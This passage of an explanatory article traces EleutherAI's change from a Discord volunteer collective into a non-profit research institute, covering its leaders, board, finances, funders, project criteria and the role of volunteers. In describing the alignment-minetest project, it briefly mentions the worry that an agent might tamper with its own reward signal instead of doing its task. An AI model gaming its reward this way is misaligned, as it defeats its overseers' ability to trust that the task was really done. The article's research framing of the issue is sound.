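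Biderman's explanation fits the departures better, because there had always been dull work and the team had finished GPT-NeoX-20B in spite of it. Neither explanation fully accounts for Leahy's departure. His farewell message said that alignment was far from solved and that he was needed elsewhere, which is a reason to leave even if EleutherAI could have paid him.

CarperAI's experience also suggests that volunteers can be useful to an organization with employees. About eight months after Castricato set out to build CarperAI, it had 13 full-time workers and more than 40 volunteers, and had released two software libraries. Volunteering may be easier when somebody else is paid to organize the work and do the boring parts, but EleutherAI doesn't say how much the volunteers did.

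### Bringing projects back to the server

Biderman had offers from companies that built language models, but felt she should stay in open-source AI. She spent the summer of 2022 quietly planning to turn EleutherAI into a non-profit research institute.

The immediate problem was getting people to work on the server again, so Biderman moved her Pythia project into a public channel and persuaded others to do the same. Aran Komatsuzaki's project went into #improved-t5, where members studied whether recent advances in one type of language model would carry over to another. Katherine Crowson's went into #k-diffusion. Biderman also helped current and former core contributors find funding to work on EleutherAI part-time, which was the first step away from volunteering. EleutherAI started to advertise its work better too, through a new Twitter account and an #announcements channel.

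Stability AI provided what EleutherAI calls critical support for all this. The company had also helped cause the lull by hiring the server's image researchers. EleutherAI doesn't say how much of the support was money and how much was compute.

As part of the plan, EleutherAI released the Pythia models on December 16, 2022. Within a week, two papers had cited them and a dozen people had written in to say they were excited.

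### The institute announced in March 2023

Leahy and Black formally stepped down when EleutherAI announced the institute. In his farewell, Leahy wrote that he was "handing full control and responsibility for EleutherAI to my trusted friends". He didn't mention a vote or consultation with members, but after two and a half years of running a Discord server, the leaders may not have thought either was needed.

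The friends were Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists Biderman as executive director and head of research, Huebner as head of alignment and Purohit as head of engineering. A board of directors would guide them, and its members would include Leahy and Colin Raffel, a researcher Biderman had met through BigScience. The NonProfit Times instead reported that Leahy would join a board of advisers. Unlike advisers, directors are legally responsible for a non-profit and can normally replace its chief executive.

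EleutherAI said that over twenty of its regular contributors were now working full-time on research. The institute spent about $1.18 million on salaries and benefits in 2023, which is less than $59,000 each for over twenty people, so some of them may have joined the staff partway through the year or had another employer.

The early funders, according to The Decoder, were

- Stability AI
- Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets
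- the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda
- Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub
- Canva, which makes design software.

Nearly all of the institute's funders were companies that sold AI products or the means to build them. Purohit told The NonProfit Times that being a non-profit had made it possible to take money from Hugging Face and Stability AI. But Stability AI was supporting EleutherAI before the institute existed, so non-profit status can't have been strictly necessary for its support. Purohit also thought that a non-profit was "more on brand" for a group that had given its models away. Biderman wanted a non-profit so that EleutherAI could keep full-time employees and carry out longer projects than a volunteer collective could manage.

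### Who leads the institute now

As of December 2026, EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists only Biderman under "Leadership", and neither Huebner nor Purohit appears there. The page names 13 people, though EleutherAI says elsewhere that it has 15 full- and part-time staff. Seven are on a team for language models, datasets and evaluation, and three are on the interpretability team, including its head, Nora Belrose. The others are Biderman, a head of policy and ethics, and an assistant to the executive director.

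EleutherAI's website doesn't list the board. The most recent public information is in the institute's 2024 tax filing, available on Siviq, a website that presents data from American non-profits' filings. The institute reported three voting directors, two of them independent. The filing lists Raffel and Emad Mostaque as board members, and the third is presumably Biderman, the only officer it lists. Leahy isn't mentioned, and EleutherAI doesn't appear to have said when he left the board or whether he ever took up the seat.

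Mostaque founded Stability AI and was its chief executive until March 2024, though LittleSis, a database of connections between influential people and organizations, still lists him in that job. At least one early funder, or its former head, therefore got a seat on the board. This is consistent with the filing's count of independent directors, because the tax form defines independence mainly by whether a director receives money from the organization, so a donor can qualify.

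The board has no separate committees. It approves the executive director's pay, and directors with a conflict of interest must stay out of the vote. The institute reported that it doesn't make its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy or financial statements public, and that no independent accountant had audited its accounts. This isn't necessarily improper for a young and fairly small charity, but it contrasts oddly with the openness of the Discord server, where strangers can watch a model train.

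### Money and the people it pays for

The institute is small for an AI lab, but it grew quickly in its first two years.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,960,567 | $2,808,142 |
| Expenses | $1,348,902 | $2,574,843 |
| Salaries and benefits (part of expenses) | $1,177,645 | $1,950,666 |
| Grants paid out (part of expenses) | $0 | $287,822 |

These figures agree with The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), which put the annual budget at under $3 million. About three-quarters of 2024 spending went to staff. The institute spent only $69,450 on information technology, which would cover little language model training, so most of its compute must have come from elsewhere. LittleSis, for example, lists a US Department of Energy grant of supercomputer time. Donated computing services don't count as revenue on the tax form,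 so the institute probably had considerably more resources than the table shows.

Nearly all the revenue was donations, mostly from a few large donors. On the tax form, charities report how much of their support came from the part of each donor's giving that exceeds 2% of the total. For 2023 and 2024 combined, this was about $4.2 million out of $4.8 million, so at least 87% of the money came from donors who each gave more than about $95,000. The public version of the filing leaves out their names, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists Open Philanthropy, Omidyar Network, Hugging Face and Stability AI as backers.

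Biderman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a prominent venture capitalist promised to raise $100 million if EleutherAI would give up its non-profit status, and that she declined. She also said that foundations regularly ask how they can know EleutherAI won't "pull an OpenAI", since OpenAI also began as a non-profit. Her refusal is decent evidence of her intentions, but it doesn't bind a future board. The governing documents are private, so outsiders can't check whether anything else would bind one.

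Paying staff has only partly solved the problem that Biderman identified in 2022. The institute can now keep people who would accept a good salary but couldn't work for nothing, though it still can't compete for people who want the highest salary. In 2024 Biderman earned $200,000, and the lowest-paid of the six people whose pay is listed in the filing, a researcher, received about $104,000. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired away EleutherAI employees at three or four times their pay. Two of the six people in the filing, Hailey Schoelkopf and Alex Mallen, are no longer on the staff page, although EleutherAI doesn't say why they left.

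### Whether EleutherAI still trains models

A small budget also limits what staff can choose to work on. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in February 2025 that EleutherAI was doing targeted research and maintaining training tools "instead of building new models". In June 2025, however, EleutherAI and its collaborators released two Comma language models, each with 7 billion parameters. They trained them on the Common Pile, a dataset of public-domain and openly licensed text, partly to find out whether such text was good enough to train on.

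The phrase about new models was the reporter's. Biderman said, more narrowly, that EleutherAI no longer focused on building the world's largest open models, because others were doing so with far bigger budgets. That is consistent with Comma, whose models are about a third the size of GPT-NeoX-20B. The Decoder had made a similar overstatement in 2023, when it wrote that the researchers would study other things "instead of developing new models". EleutherAI has mostly stopped trying to provide the largest open model, but it still trains models when it needs them to answer a research question.

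### How the institute chooses projects

The clearest published criteria are in EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, the blog version of Huebner's post. It says that alignment is still too unsettled a field for EleutherAI to commit to one plan, because researchers keep proposing strategies and then finding fundamental problems with them. Instead, EleutherAI would look for projects that meet three conditions:

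- Volunteers, partners and collaborators are enthusiastic about the project.
- EleutherAI believes that the project won't cause a net increase in existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.
- Either EleutherAI is better equipped for the project than anyone else in the field, or the project seems interesting or important and others are neglecting it.

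Interpretability did well on the first and last of these, because people on the server were already keen on it and EleutherAI had the models and experience to study larger systems than most independent researchers could. A more unusual choice was alignment-minetest, a project to turn an open-source engine for block-building games into a place to test AI agents. One worry was that an agent might learn to tamper with its own reward signal instead of doing its task. Volunteers had no special advantage in this work, so the project presumably appealed because few others were doing it.

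The condition about risk is much harder to apply. Research that explains how a model works might make AI safer and also help someone build a more powerful model. EleutherAI said it would check for this even when a project was meant to help alignment, but it didn't say how it would check or who would decide, and it gave no example of a project that had failed the check.

Members still seem able to simply start working, as they could before these criteria. EleutherAI wrote that it would consider projects carefully before embarking on them or giving them resources, so the criteria probably matter most when a project needs staff time or a lot of compute. The language-model team may handle some of these requests, since the staff page lists it as responsible for supporting high-performance computing "for internal and external groups".

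Funders also influence what gets done. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, recommended a grant of $2,642,273 to EleutherAI over four years. The grant was for Belrose's interpretability research and for hiring researchers to assist her. If paid in equal yearly amounts, it would be about $660,000 a year, almost a quarter of the institute's 2024 revenue.

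A grant like this gives one researcher a lot of freedom. Belrose doesn't have to persuade volunteers to help, and she can pay people to do the dull work that Leahy complained about. But EleutherAI presumably can't spend the money on something else if its members lose interest in interpretability, and it would have to talk to the funder if Belrose left.

Still, the direction didn't come entirely from the foundation. Belrose had come to EleutherAI through the server and revived the Tuned Lens there with help from volunteers. Biderman also cited the sparse autoencoder paper, whose main authors weren't on EleutherAI's staff page or in its list of top earners, among the work that had interested Open Philanthropy. Research on the server seems to have helped attract the money, which made interpretability a larger and more permanent part of the institute.

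### Support for other groups

EleutherAI also gives grants, compute, technical support and fiscal sponsorship to groups that set their own direction. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives donations on behalf of a group that isn't a charity itself. This can allow a small research group to accept its first grant without first setting up a legal organization, a bank account and a payroll.

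EleutherAI's current partners include the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer collective that traces where AI training data came from and who has rights to it, and UniverseTBD, which applies AI to astrophysics. It also co-founded the EvalEval Coalition with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh to improve how researchers test AI systems and report the results. EleutherAI says it doesn't want to absorb every promising group and would prefer them to become independent.

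The institute reports distributing more than $1 million for community projects. Its tax filing shows no grants in 2023. In 2024, it shows $277,822 paid to individuals in the United States and $10,000 to a non-profit called Out in Science for conference scholarships. Even if all of this counts toward the total, more than $700,000 remains. EleutherAI may have paid out much more in 2025 and 2026, or it may be counting other support, such as money it held for groups it sponsors.

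### What say volunteers have

No public document gives volunteers a vote, a board seat or any other formal role in running EleutherAI. In its 2024 filing, the institute reported that it had no members in the legal sense, that no one outside the board could elect or appoint directors, and that none of the board's decisions needed anyone else's approval. Anyone on the server may still consider themselves a member of EleutherAI. The institute's unpublished governing documents could promise to consult volunteers, though it would be odd not to tell the volunteers.

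This may matter less in daily work. As of December 2026, EleutherAI has about as many employees as regular volunteers and outside collaborators, and says it doesn't strongly differentiate between them on the server. A volunteer can start a project without permission, argue with Biderman in a public channel, or stop working on a project that bores them. The condition about enthusiasm also gives volunteers some influence, although the institute could meet it with a project that only its partners liked.

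Volunteers can't decide how to spend the budget, whom to hire or which grants to apply for. These decisions matter more than they did in 2021, when there was hardly any budget and almost everyone was a volunteer. A volunteer who wants to influence these decisions has to persuade the staff or join the staff. Schoelkopf joined. She credited her start at EleutherAI to being in the right place at the right time, did much of the work on Pythia, and was a senior researcher at the institute by 2024.
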